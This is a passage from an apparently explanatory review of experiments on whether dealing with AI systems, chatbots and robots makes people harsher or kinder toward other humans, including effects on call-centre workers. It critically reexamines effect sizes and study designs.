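Punishment was much rarer in the first experiment, probably because the later ones added a fair player who gained if the participant punished the unfair one. The odds ratios are still very similar. Zhang and colleagues ran Experiment 2a a year before the release of ChatGPT and Experiment 2b a year after it, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to change the result. Experiment 3 is the largest of the four and also the strongest, because the unfair decision was about time and the later choice had real financial consequences.

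People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human who made the same decision, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this made them less eager to punish injustice afterwards. In *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025), Longoni, one of the researchers, describes people as becoming desensitised to injustice.

The same percentages would appear if the AI had no effect and the unfair human made people angry, since people who have just been cheated by another person may want to punish a wrongdoer. To tell whether the AI made people indifferent or the human made them angry, the experiment would need a group that received no unfair treatment before the second game. Harrell and Traeger also point out that nobody in these experiments dealt with a fair or neutral AI. If the AI did reduce punishment, the cause may have been its unfairness or any contact with an AI.

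These experiments also don't directly test whether giving orders to chatbots makes people harsher, because the participants were subject to the AI's decisions and had no chance to use it as an instrument. Afterwards, they were more lenient towards a wrongdoer, though this was worse for the victim. The result is more relevant to employers who let software assign shifts, or banks that let it reject loans, than to people who give chatbots orders without saying "please".

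### Praising and blaming ChatGPT

Bernays and colleagues told people how to treat the AI. They recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work and gave them two tasks to do with ChatGPT. The first was to write a public statement for a toy company after one of its toys had led to health complaints. The second was to get advice on whether the company should warn its customers, though a warning might bankrupt it and eliminate 200 jobs.

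After ChatGPT's first answer to each task, participants had two turns to get a better one. One group had to express anger, one had to blame ChatGPT and tell it to feel ashamed of its work, one had to praise it and tell it to feel proud, and one had to stay neutral. Everyone then had five minutes to reply to an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical test before a product release. They had to write as they would in real life, without AI help.

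To catch participants who cheated by pasting the task into a chatbot, Bernays and colleagues hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious". Nineteen replies contained the word and were excluded. After other exclusions, 151 emails remained. Two raters scored them from 1 to 5 without knowing who had been in which group.

Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion (2.21 against 1.38), hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61) than emails from people who had praised it. Calculated from the standard deviations that Bernays and colleagues report, these gaps are equivalent to a d of 0.7 to 0.8, about three times the effect in the caption studies. But the estimates are rough because each group had only about 38 people. For negative emotion, a d from about 0.2 to 1.2 would fit the data.

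Comparing the blame group with the neutral group is the natural way to test whether being hostile to an AI makes people more hostile to others. Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between these two groups' emails. The only differences they report are between the blame and praise groups. They report none for the people who expressed anger, although anger might seem the emotion most likely to carry over.

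Praise may therefore have made people gentler, and blame may have had little or no effect. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect of blame. With 38 people in each, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if d was about 0.65 or more. An effect of blame as small as the one in the caption studies would usually have gone undetected. Bernays and colleagues conclude that people become more hostile after blaming ChatGPT, but their evidence shows only that people are more hostile after blaming it than after praising it.

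Even a clear difference from the neutral group could have had another explanation. Participants had followed an instruction to shame a poor performer in the first two tasks, and the third also had them write to a poor performer. Some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to shame this one too. Jamie also didn't exist, so nobody had to worry about hurting a real person's feelings.

### Harsher after the AI, or kinder after the human?

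Three of the four teams compared people who had dealt with an AI to only one other group, people who thought they had dealt with a human, so their results can't show whether dealing with an AI made people harsher or believing they had dealt with a human made them kinder.

If using AI makes people harsher, someone who starts using a chatbot for work they used to do alone will become slightly harsher to colleagues. If instead human company makes people kinder, that user won't change, but someone who starts asking a chatbot for help instead of a colleague will become less kind. Tey and colleagues suggest a "cool down" period between using an AI and making an important judgement about a person, which would help only in the first case. In the second, it would make more sense to let people talk to someone before making the judgement.

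The chat logs at least slightly support the explanation that people were kinder after interacting with a human, since they were more cheerful with Alex. But they were also much more demanding with the AI, which would have to be true if interacting with it made them harsher to others.

Research on automated shops offers a partial answer because one of its experiments included a baseline. *Could AI Be Making Us Less Kind?* (2026), a summary from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes experiments in which people were less willing to donate or volunteer after using or imagining shops, hotels and restaurants run by AI or robots. Sharon Ng and two co-authors attribute this to people feeling less connected to others. The difference largely disappeared when they first reminded participants of their social relationships.

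In the experiment with the baseline, 390 people either imagined shopping in an automated grocery store, imagined shopping in a staffed one, or described their own most recent shopping trip. They could then choose to write an encouraging letter to orphans. The letters averaged 29 words among people who imagined the automated store, 32 among those who imagined the staffed store, and 34 among those who described their own trip. From these averages alone, the automated store seems to have made people less kind, and the staffed one seems to have had no effect.

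The evidence for this is much weaker than it looks. Some people wrote nothing and others wrote hundreds of words, so the standard deviation was around 40 words. The five-word gap between the automated store and the ordinary trip is only about 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). With roughly 130 people in each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Ng and her co-authors reported a highly significant difference because they used Poisson regression, which assumes a standard deviation of only five to six words for letters of this length.

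Other experiments in the series found larger differences, but mostly between automated and staffed services, so the original ambiguity returns. In one, students listened to a talk by a hotel receptionist called Edgar, who was either a humanoid robot or a man. Edgar then asked them to fill in either a short survey or a longer, more helpful one. About 45 percent chose the long survey when Edgar was a robot, compared with 61 percent when he was a man. Since the request came from Edgar, the students may only have been less willing to do a favour for a robot. None of the people in these experiments were giving orders to a chatbot, so the shop research concerns the loss of human contact more than instrumental treatment.

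All four teams also measured effects very soon after the first exchange. Harrell and Traeger's participants finished the whole experiment, including both games, in less than 13 minutes on average. There is separate evidence on whether these effects last. Gu and colleagues accept that most existing results are short-term. They add that researchers have hardly tested who is most susceptible, for example, whether heavy users or people with especially deferential chatbots are more affected.

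### A null result and some neighbouring tests

So far, most repetitions of these experiments come from the original teams. The most relevant null result is in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). Having an AI in a group did not weaken people's cooperation in that group or in a later game, though the researchers had expected it to do both.

The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which the instructions described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among all four players, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it and 1.5 tokens to the group. Players saw the group's total after each round, but not individual contributions.

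Groups with a supposed AI contributed only 0.4 tokens less per person than groups with a supposed human, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens either way. That limit is about 0.24 standard deviations, the same size as the effect in the caption studies. The study therefore showed that the groups behaved similarly, at least in their contributions, rather than just failing to find a difference. However, Mutzner and colleagues did not preregister the 5-token limit.

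To test for spillover, each participant then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group. People from the two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates, and those from groups with a supposed AI may have cooperated slightly more. But yes-or-no choices from 236 people give only an imprecise estimate. If about half the people in each kind of group cooperated, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 13 percentage points.

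That margin is small enough to be evidence against an effect as large as the one in Harrell and Traeger's first study. An odds ratio of 0.48 would lower cooperation from 50 percent to about 32 percent, a drop of 18 points. The odds ratio of 0.74 from their second study would lower it by only 7 or 8 points, which this experiment could easily miss. So the null result doesn't contradict the second estimate, which is the better of the two.

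The setting was also a weak test of contact with AI. The supposed AI was one of four players, and nobody could tell which contributions it had made. Mutzner and colleagues think this anonymity and the presence of two other humans in the group may explain why the label made no difference. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted the instructions' description of the group, though excluding them didn't change the main result. The later partner also came from the same group, whereas spillover usually concerns how people treat someone new.

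There is other evidence that AI can affect how people deal with one another, but it doesn't concern harshness. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language human teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. This makes it more plausible that ways of talking pass from AI to people, but a team can pick up an AI's vocabulary without its members becoming less considerate.

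Che, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Spillover of Empathy*, registered a trial to test whether a chatbot's empathy affects how people help others. Participants have a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that responds to a recent personal experience with high or low empathy, or they talk to a chatbot about a neutral topic. The researchers then measure how willing each person is to help another participant, and how good the help is. Unlike in the caption studies, everyone has an AI partner, and the type of conversation varies. The neutral group should help show whether any difference arises because high empathy makes people more helpful or because low empathy makes them less helpful.

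## Does humanlike AI make people seem less human?

Using a chatbot may change how someone sees other people, even if they have never been rude to it. Assimilation predicts that people will seem a little more like machines as machines come to seem more human. Researchers test this by making sure all participants know they are looking at a machine and varying how humanlike it seems.

### What a description can change

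The simplest way to make a machine seem more humanlike is to describe it differently. The description could affect what people believe about the machine, how they treat it, or how they treat each other.

The videos that Chen and colleagues showed participants mainly changed what people believed about language models. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had watched the companion video rated language models about half a point higher than the other groups did, averaging 2.15 versus 1.62 for emotional capacities and 5.00 versus 4.47 for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things. They still thought that language models feel very little. A second experiment, with 604 new participants nine months later, produced a similar shift.

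Participants in the second experiment also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had watched. But the machine video made people less likely to go along with Theta when it contradicted itself. Chen and colleagues did not measure how participants treated other people.

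In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) measured how people treat a machine. They gave 101 people a mallet and told them to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot. Some people first read that the robot was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Those people waited an average of 5.4 seconds before striking, compared with 3.5 seconds for people who had read no story.

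The name probably didn't cause their hesitation. Another group, who read that "this object" had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since, waited 6.1 seconds even though it had no name. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the stories had a clear effect only when the robot sat still. People who scored high on a test of concern for others also waited longer, which suggests that at least some of the hesitation came from sympathy. But feeling sorry for a robot doesn't necessarily make someone kinder to other people.

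In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), humanlike design made an AI seem more human to users, but did not change how competent they thought it was or whether they thought it shared their goals.

### How people could come to seem like machines

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) measured how people see and treat one another. Their theory draws on research into how one example affects judgements of a whole group. People who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal say they trust politicians in general less, because that politician is now part of their picture of the group. Kim and McGill argue that an AI with emotional skills can become part of people's picture of humans in the same way. Since people still think the AI has less of a mind than a human does, including it makes humans in general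 seem less human.

Kim and McGill don't give a formula, but a weighted average captures the logic. Let H be how human people seem when AI plays no part in the judgement, A how human the AI seems, and w the weight that AI has in the picture. People will then seem this human:

$$(1-w)H + wA = H - w(H-A)$$

If w is zero, the AI has no effect. Making the AI more humanlike raises A, which would reduce the loss if w stayed the same. But it can also raise w, because people include the AI only if it seems similar enough to a human.

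In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description, which called it a search-and-rescue robot. They then considered three harsh workplace practices: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track their movements. People who had seen the robot dance thought it had more of a mind and were more supportive of these practices, although support was low in both groups. Both groups had about the same general attitude towards humans, so those who saw the dancing didn't simply like people less.

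Kim and McGill describe a similar experiment with 202 people and a smart exercise mirror in their *Methodological Details Appendix AI-induced dehumanization*. Participants supported the harsh practices more when the description emphasised the mirror's encouraging messages than when it emphasised measurements of posture (d = 0.40).

Kim and McGill tested which abilities matter by having 651 people read about one of three AI programs. One offered therapy and responded to subtle emotions, one made complex medical diagnoses, and one just summarised survey answers. Participants then rated how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fitted people in general. Those who read about the therapy program gave more dehumanising ratings than either other group. The diagnosis program seemed intelligent but not emotional, and it had no clear effect compared with the survey program.

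In the fourth experiment, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing either its impressive emotional skills or its lack of real feeling. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read about emotional skills rated AI higher than the other group did (40.9 versus 26.6) and the stranger lower (77.8 versus 83.4). Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a $25 prize draw.

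These ratings give a rough idea of the weight in the formula. If AI had no weight for people who read about its lack of feeling, then for the other group

$$w = \frac{83.4 - 77.8}{83.4 - 40.9} \approx 0.13$$

They judged the stranger as if AI made up about an eighth of their picture of a person.

In the last experiment, 331 participants read about a customer service virtual assistant that either adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs or summarised their details so that they wouldn't have to repeat them. Those who read about the assistant that adapted its tone rated a human operator 83.7 on the same scale, compared with 88.3 in the other group (d = 0.23). Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of the company's customer service staff.

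These are the main results, including those of the second experiment, in which some of the robots had superhuman vision. The odds ratios can be calculated from the percentages.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | Dancing robot vs parkour robot | Support for harsh practices (1–7) | 3.04 vs 2.64 | d = 0.38 |
| 2, ordinary vision | 451 in the whole experiment | Dancing robot vs parkour robot | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 3.32 vs 2.99 | d = 0.32 |
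| 2, superhuman vision | Same experiment | Dancing robot vs parkour robot | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 2.83 vs 3.16 | d = −0.37 |
| 3 | 651 | Therapy program vs survey program | Dehumanisation (1–7) | 3.12 vs 2.86 | d = 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | AI with emotional skills vs AI without real feeling | Chose Amazon | 65% vs 52% | Odds ratio 1.7 |
| 5 | 331 | Emotional assistant vs practical assistant | Donated the bonus | 37% vs 50% | Odds ratio 0.59 |

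These effects are small to moderate, and the smallest are about the size of the one Tey and colleagues found when people rated a stranger's joke.

### Why superhuman vision reversed the effect

In the second experiment, some participants read that Atlas could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. In this group, those who watched the robot dance saw humans as more human than those who watched it do parkour did. With the ordinary robot, the dance had the opposite effect.

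Kim and McGill explain the reversal with the same theory of judgement. People include a moderate example in their picture of a group, but they leave out an extreme one and compare the group with it. A dancing robot with X-ray vision is obviously not a kind of person, so it draws attention to what is special about people.

The reversal also counts against the idea that people dehumanise others because machines make humans look incompetent. If so, a robot with superior abilities should have increased dehumanisation. In a separate test with 308 people, the robot's extra vision made no clear difference to how much of a mind they thought it had. So the effect seems to depend on whether people group the robot with humans, as well as on how much of a mind they think it has.

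Kim and McGill therefore advise companies to emphasise what their AI can do that people can't, and to make clear that any emotional skills it has are different from human ones. They also suggest that companies tell customers when they are being transferred from a virtual assistant to a person. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* repeats both recommendations.

These experiments directly support only the advice about nonhuman abilities, and that support comes from a single robot. Superhuman vision did not reduce dehumanisation for the parkour robot (3.16 with it and 2.99 without it, a difference that could be due to chance), so the advice may help only when an AI already seems emotional. Kim and McGill say the reminder about human employees needs testing.

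It is also unclear what will happen as machines become more humanlike. In the weighted average, the loss is w(H − A), so it shrinks if people come to see AI as almost human. A machine that seems halfway human could therefore do more harm than one that seems completely human. For example, if H is 83, A rises to 80 and w rises to 0.5, people lose only 1.5 points, compared with about 5.6 in the gift-card experiment.

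People may resist seeing machines as fully human, though. In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) report six experiments on robots that are indistinguishable from humans in how they look and think. People still denied these robots humanlike capabilities because they wanted to favour their own species. Kim and McGill also suggest that very realistic robots could threaten people's sense of being special, which might lead them to see more humanity in each other.

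### Weak points in the evidence

Kim and McGill registered their plans for all five main experiments in advance, and the results fit the theory across robots, articles and fictional products. It is less certain that humanlike AI made people harsher, because most of the experiments compared a more emotional machine with a less emotional one. The less emotional machine may instead have made people kinder.

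The gift-card experiment is especially open to this explanation because the article about AI's limits also praised humans, saying that AI lacked "the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect with people. Readers may have rated a stranger as more human because they had just read praise for humans. The therapy-program experiment has a better comparison group because the description of the survey program had no such message, but that group still read about an AI.

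One of the additional experiments did include groups with no AI. Its 844 participants read about a furniture-shopping website and said how many of 5,000 bonus points, worth about $50, they would give to charity if they won them. People offered an average of 1,318 points when the site used AI with a friendly mascot and a conversational style, and 1,716 when it used AI without those features. Kim and McGill treat this as another case of humanlike AI reducing generosity.

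But people who read about a plain website with no AI offered 1,401 points, almost as few as those who read about the humanlike AI. The gap between these two groups is only about 0.05 standard deviations. Compared with an ordinary website, then, the humanlike AI made little difference, and the plain AI may have made people more generous. (Generosity after the plain AI was not quite significantly higher than after the plain website, so this could also be chance.)

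People may have made these choices for other reasons. An article about astonishing AI could make readers feel warmer towards Amazon because it is a technology company, without changing their view of its workers. A virtual assistant that soothes customers could make human workers' jobs sound less stressful, so a fund for their mental health would seem less necessary.

Kim and McGill estimated how much of the effect on choices came through assimilation, the predicted path in which AI seems more human and people therefore seem less human. This part of the effect was statistically significant in both experiments, but it was less than a tenth of the total. On a logarithmic scale, it was 0.04 out of 0.51 for the gift cards and 0.03 out of 0.54 for the donations. A single slider rating is a crude measure, so the true share could be larger, but assimilation doesn't explain most of what the experiments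 found.

The word "assimilation" can also make the drop in people's standing sound larger than it was. In the gift-card experiment, the gap between the stranger and AI narrowed by about 20 points, of which 14 came from AI seeming more human and fewer than 6 from the stranger seeming less human.

Participants in these experiments watched a short video or read a description, then immediately answered questions. None of them talked to an AI. The experiments measured opinions about imaginary workplaces, a choice between two shops, and small donations. Kim and McGill say the exposure changed attitudes "at least transiently". None of the experiments shows that people who use a warm chatbot every day are unkind to waiters or colleagues.

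Using an AI could strengthen the effect, because a conversation is more vivid than a description, or weaken it, because users discover the AI's limits. Chen and colleagues found some evidence of weakening. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already answered questions with Theta's help rated language models' cognitive capacities lower than those who hadn't (5.41 against 5.83). But Theta contradicted itself in half of its answers, and using it had no clear effect on beliefs about emotional capacities, which matter most for assimilation.

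In *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, Dolan (2025) quotes Kim as saying that the research doesn't suggest AI is "inherently harmful" to social life. Kim thinks the problem arises when people unconsciously judge humans and AI by the same standard of humanness.

### If people see a mind, does their conduct carry over?

Guingrich and Graziano expect humanlike AI to produce a different result, because the practice effect they describe depends on how people behave towards the machine. They think the effect is stronger when the machine seems conscious, because users then apply the same schema, or mental model, that they apply to human minds.

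Someone who insists that a chatbot is just a program, and believes it, may still interpret its behaviour as if it had thoughts. In a survey of 469 people cited by Guingrich and Graziano, Banks described either a human or one of three AI agents, all called Ray. For the humanlike AI, Banks found no correlation between how people explained Ray's behaviour and whether they said, when asked directly, that Ray had a mind.

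Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Velez and colleagues as evidence that schemas affect later behaviour. The 184 participants played a video game with a partner they believed was either a human or a computer, then played a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. A helpful human partner made participants more generous to the stranger, while a helpful computer partner made them less generous. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the computer player was too unlike a person for its help to make participants more generous to others, and that modern AI might be similar enough.

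Harrell and Traeger's much larger experiments don't fit this explanation well. A partner's cooperation carried over about as strongly when people thought the partner was a bot as when they thought it was a person, even though they felt less empathy for supposed bots and so probably saw less of a mind in them. Behaviour can apparently carry over without people seeing much of a mind in the partner. However, those experiments varied how the partner behaved, while Guingrich and Graziano's theory is mainly about how the user behaves.

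Guingrich and Graziano accept that there is limited, and sometimes indirect, evidence that interacting with AI affects how people later treat others. They propose an agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that would require companies to test AI on groups of users for short- and long-term psychological effects before releasing it. They also suggest that chatbots could help people who find conflict difficult. Because a chatbot doesn't get tired or upset, they could practise handling conflict patiently as often as they like.

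Kim and McGill's results don't contradict this theory, because their participants had no chance to be kind or cruel to a machine. Both effects could occur in the same person.

An experiment could separate the two effects by having people chat with the same AI, randomly presenting it as a tool or a companion, and randomly asking participants to be kind or curt to it. The researchers would then measure how each participant treats a stranger. If assimilation matters, people should treat the stranger worse after the companion version, even if they were kind to it. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the companion version should increase the difference between how kind and curt participants treat the stranger. The experiment would also need a group that didn't chat with anything.

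### Robots as a common outsider

Machines might also make people feel closer to one another. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue that robots make differences of race, religion and nationality seem smaller. As they put it, "Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, but at least they eat." They call the resulting sense of closeness to all humans panhumanism.

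In one of their experiments, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that this was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking jobs were less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and named fewer of these groups as unwelcome neighbours (d = 0.22 for both). There was no neutral article, so the difference might have arisen because the "myth" article increased prejudice, not because the other article reduced it.

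In a larger experiment, 599 people rated members of the same groups as possible doctors, politicians, military commanders, bosses and spouses for their children. Half also rated a humanoid robot for each role, and they rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as reduced prejudice, but people may just have used the scale differently. A parent may give an immigrant son-in-law a higher score when the alternative is a robot, without feeling any warmer towards immigrants.

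A test with imaginary money is less open to that objection. Jackson and colleagues asked 729 people to distribute bonuses averaging $100 to workers in a future community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The smaller gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, but that change could be due to chance.

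In a further experiment, 583 people wrote about the growing robot workforce, a time when they were anxious, or their breakfast. Those who wrote about robots then placed about one more group, out of 12, in the same category as themselves than the others did, but they were not less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues still argue that robots reduced prejudice indirectly, because people who identified with more groups were less prejudiced.

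Each extra group people identified with was associated with 0.12 points less anxiety about other groups on a seven-point scale, so the predicted reduction from adding one group was very small. The uncertainty in the overall estimate was larger than that reduction, so the experiment could neither confirm nor rule it out. People who identify with more groups may also be less prejudiced for other reasons.

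Jackson and colleagues' argument is compatible with Kim and McGill's, because both depend on what people count as human. If people see a robot as clearly nonhuman, as with Atlas and its X-ray vision, they have something in common with each other that the robot lacks. But they may judge humans by a lower standard if they see an AI as partly human.

Presenting AI as a being doesn't determine where people draw that line. In the bonus experiment, the robots lived and worked beside humans with relatively equal status, so they were presented more as beings than as tools, yet people still discriminated less against each other. A robot colleague may therefore have a different effect from a chatbot that offers emotional support, especially if the robot competes with people for jobs.

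Robots also don't guarantee solidarity among people. IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, which summarizes the research, notes that prejudice is high in the countries where automation is fastest. When jobs disappear gradually with no obvious cause, people may blame other groups for the competition. Workers are more likely to feel a sense of shared humanity when they can see that robots are replacing them.

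### How each framing could do harm

Presenting AI as a being would do harm mainly through assimilation, in which people come to see humans as more like machines. *AI Automatons* (2025) discusses the related concern that machines expressing feelings they can't have may devalue real emotion and make it harder for people to bond. Kim and McGill add that companies might start expecting employees to work longer with fewer breaks, as machines do.

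Lonely people may be more exposed to this risk. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research in which people who were told they would probably end up alone attributed more mind to AI agents. Lonely people are also likely customers for companion apps.

Framing AI as a tool would do harm mainly by having people practice giving orders. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, little of this practice should carry over to how people treat each other as long as the tool doesn't seem to have a mind, but companies can't guarantee that it won't seem to have one just by calling it a tool. They describe an experiment in which Stein and colleagues showed 134 people either a text chatbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face. People credited the robot with more mind than the chatbot, even when told the robot ran on a simple algorithm.

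A product that looks or sounds human but exists to take orders could therefore do harm in both ways. Its users would practise giving commands to something that seems partly human, and they would also come to see humans as more like machines. Many assistants have had female names and voices, and *AI Automatons* describes a concern that humanising AI and dehumanising women "go hand in hand". A plain text assistant with obviously nonhuman abilities would avoid most of the risk of assimilation, but its users would still practise giving orders.

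## What happens to service workers?

If the laboratory effects also occur in daily life, the customer service staff who take over from chatbots should notice them. There are still many of these workers. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that call-centre employment was growing, particularly overseas, even though some companies had cut support jobs because of AI.

A customer who wants a refund might explain the problem to a chatbot three times, get the same useless answer each time, then reach a human worker and insult him. She may be angry that the chatbot failed, she may still be in the habit of giving orders, or she may think the worker is another bot. Anger and habit would both be spillover, but only habit would be norm leakage. Mistaking the worker for a bot would not necessarily be either.

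### Anger at the chatbot

Workers report more complaints since their employers introduced AI. *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Lee, 2026) describes a union survey of 168 call-centre workers, 63.1 percent of whom had dealt with complaints about AI systems. The average number of complaints per day rose from 8.55 before the introduction of AI to 10.08 afterwards, an increase of 18 percent. The sample is small, the workers probably estimated these numbers from memory, and a union has reasons to publicise bad conditions. A complaint about AI also isn't necessarily an insult to the worker who hears it.

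Aggression seems to depend partly on when customers learn they can talk to a person. QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* summarises a study of chatbot failures by Huang and Dootson. Customers who heard about the human option only after the failure were more likely than those who heard about it early to react emotionally, which can lead to aggression. The result reversed for customers who felt they were taking a very active part in the service. Huang and Dootson suggest that mentioning human staff early made these customers wonder why the company hadn't valued them enough to start with a person.

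The best field data on handovers come from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 support chats from August 2024, involving 647 workers. The company randomly gave some workers an AI agent that handled routine requests under their supervision, while the others handled every chat themselves. Customers with routine requests rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI was involved, but they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

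Workers took over from the AI in 65 percent of its chats. Sometimes monitoring software alerted them because the request was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. Other times they stepped in before the software alerted them. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that a human had handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Change in rating | Change in length | Change in repeat contacts |
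|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called a human because the request was too hard | 44.1% | None detected | +19.1% | None detected |
| Software called a human because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | −0.93 | +40.8% | +6 points |
| Human took over first | 12.3% | −0.52 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (could be chance) |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | −64.6% | None detected |

Among chats handed over to a human, ratings dropped most, by 0.93 points, when the customer was already frustrated. The AI may not have caused the whole drop, because some of these customers would have been unhappy with anyone. Wang and colleagues matched chats on characteristics of the customer, the worker and the request, but the customers in the comparison group may not have been equally frustrated. When each drop is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the lost rating points came from customers who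 never reached a human, and less than a fifth came from frustrated customers who did.

The workers also replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution after these handovers, although their messages were about as empathetic as after other handovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers had given up on customers they didn't expect to win back. The workers also had little pay to lose by giving up, because Alibaba paid for routine chats by volume, without the quality bonus that applied to other chats. Poor service after a handover could make an angry customer angrier. But the experiment measured ratings, not insults, so it can't show how the customers spoke to the workers.

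Customers who arrive angry may react worse to a chatbot with a human personality. In an experiment from *Blame the Bot*, by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 197 people imagined that they had bought a broken camera. Some read a version with delays and useless phone calls, designed to make them angry. Everyone then used either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot with a name and a face. Those who had read the frustrating version gave Jamie an average of 2.09 stars out of five and the plain system 2.58. Among those who had read a neutral version, Jamie scored slightly higher than the plain system, though that difference could be due to chance.

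Crolic and colleagues argue that a humanlike bot raises expectations and then fails to meet them, and that angry people are quicker to blame and punish. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when people expected less of the humanlike bot. In another, there was no such effect when the bot solved the problem.

They also looked at 461,689 real sessions with a telecommunications company's chatbot. Among angry customers, those who used the bot's name were less satisfied than those who didn't. This evidence is weaker because customers hardly ever used the name, and an angry person who writes "thanks a lot, Jamie" may not be treating the bot as human. The two results make it plausible that customers whom humanlike bots fail are in a worse mood when they reach a person, but neither shows that such bots lead to abuse of staff.

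AI can also make customers more pleasant. *Generative AI at Work* (2025) found that when support agents worked with an AI assistant, customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. Customers seem to respond to the quality of the service, which the AI improved.

### Habits from the chat

The clearest sign of a habit would be a customer who was curt with the human even though the chatbot had worked well. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment with 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company. Their chat service introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but employees answered as Lisa whenever the software couldn't interpret a message.

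Gnewuch and colleagues randomly varied whether Lisa's welcome message mentioned that a human colleague might read the customer's messages. Customers who saw this wrote an average of 8.75 words per message, compared with 7.12 for those who didn't (d of about 0.3). They also wrote more complete sentences. In a second experiment, with 288 people, participants seemed to do this because they wanted to make a good impression.

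This supports the idea that people compartmentalise. The customers wrote differently to machines than to people, and one sentence was enough to make them switch.

Other customers learned about the human only when Lisa transferred them. They wrote 7.21 words per message, almost the same as customers who were never told. In a statistical model that combined several features of their writing, the late notice had an effect, but less than half as large as that of the early notice. This is consistent with habit, since people who started with clipped keywords may have kept writing that way after a human took over.

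However, the averages include everything customers wrote before the handover, and more than a third of the customers due to see the late notice never saw it, because no employee stepped in. A typical customer sent fewer than five messages. Comparing each customer's messages before and after the notice would be a better test. That test would also need to measure courtesy, since a short message can be polite.

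Customers might also pick up bad manners from each other. Taeshik Gong's team showed people videos of a customer mistreating a service robot. According to Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), some viewers came to see the rudeness as normal, while others felt empathy for the robot. In *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025), Gong warns that disrespect towards robots could lower "the threshold for mistreatment of employees". His warning about employees is a guess, because the experiments were about robots.

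*Artificial intelligence service reduces customer citizenship behavior for warm brands* (Guan and Chen, 2023) reports two experiments, with 140 and 200 people, in which customers of brands with a warm image were less inclined to do voluntary favours after AI service than after human service. As in most of the carryover experiments, human service may have made people more generous, rather than AI service making them less so.

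### A harder mix of calls

Service workers could face more hostility even if chatbots changed nobody's behaviour. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call-centre work, explains that AI handles the simple requests, so staff spend most of their time on the complicated ones that make customers angry. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the same pattern in South Africa's outsourcing industry, where the problems left for humans take longer to solve.

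Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20 percent of call-centre conversations involve hostile or complaining customers. Suppose that 20 of 100 callers are angry, and that a chatbot then takes over 60 easy calls, of which 5 are angry. The staff are left with 40 calls, 15 of them angry:

$$\frac{20}{100} = 20\% \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{15}{40} = 37.5\%$$

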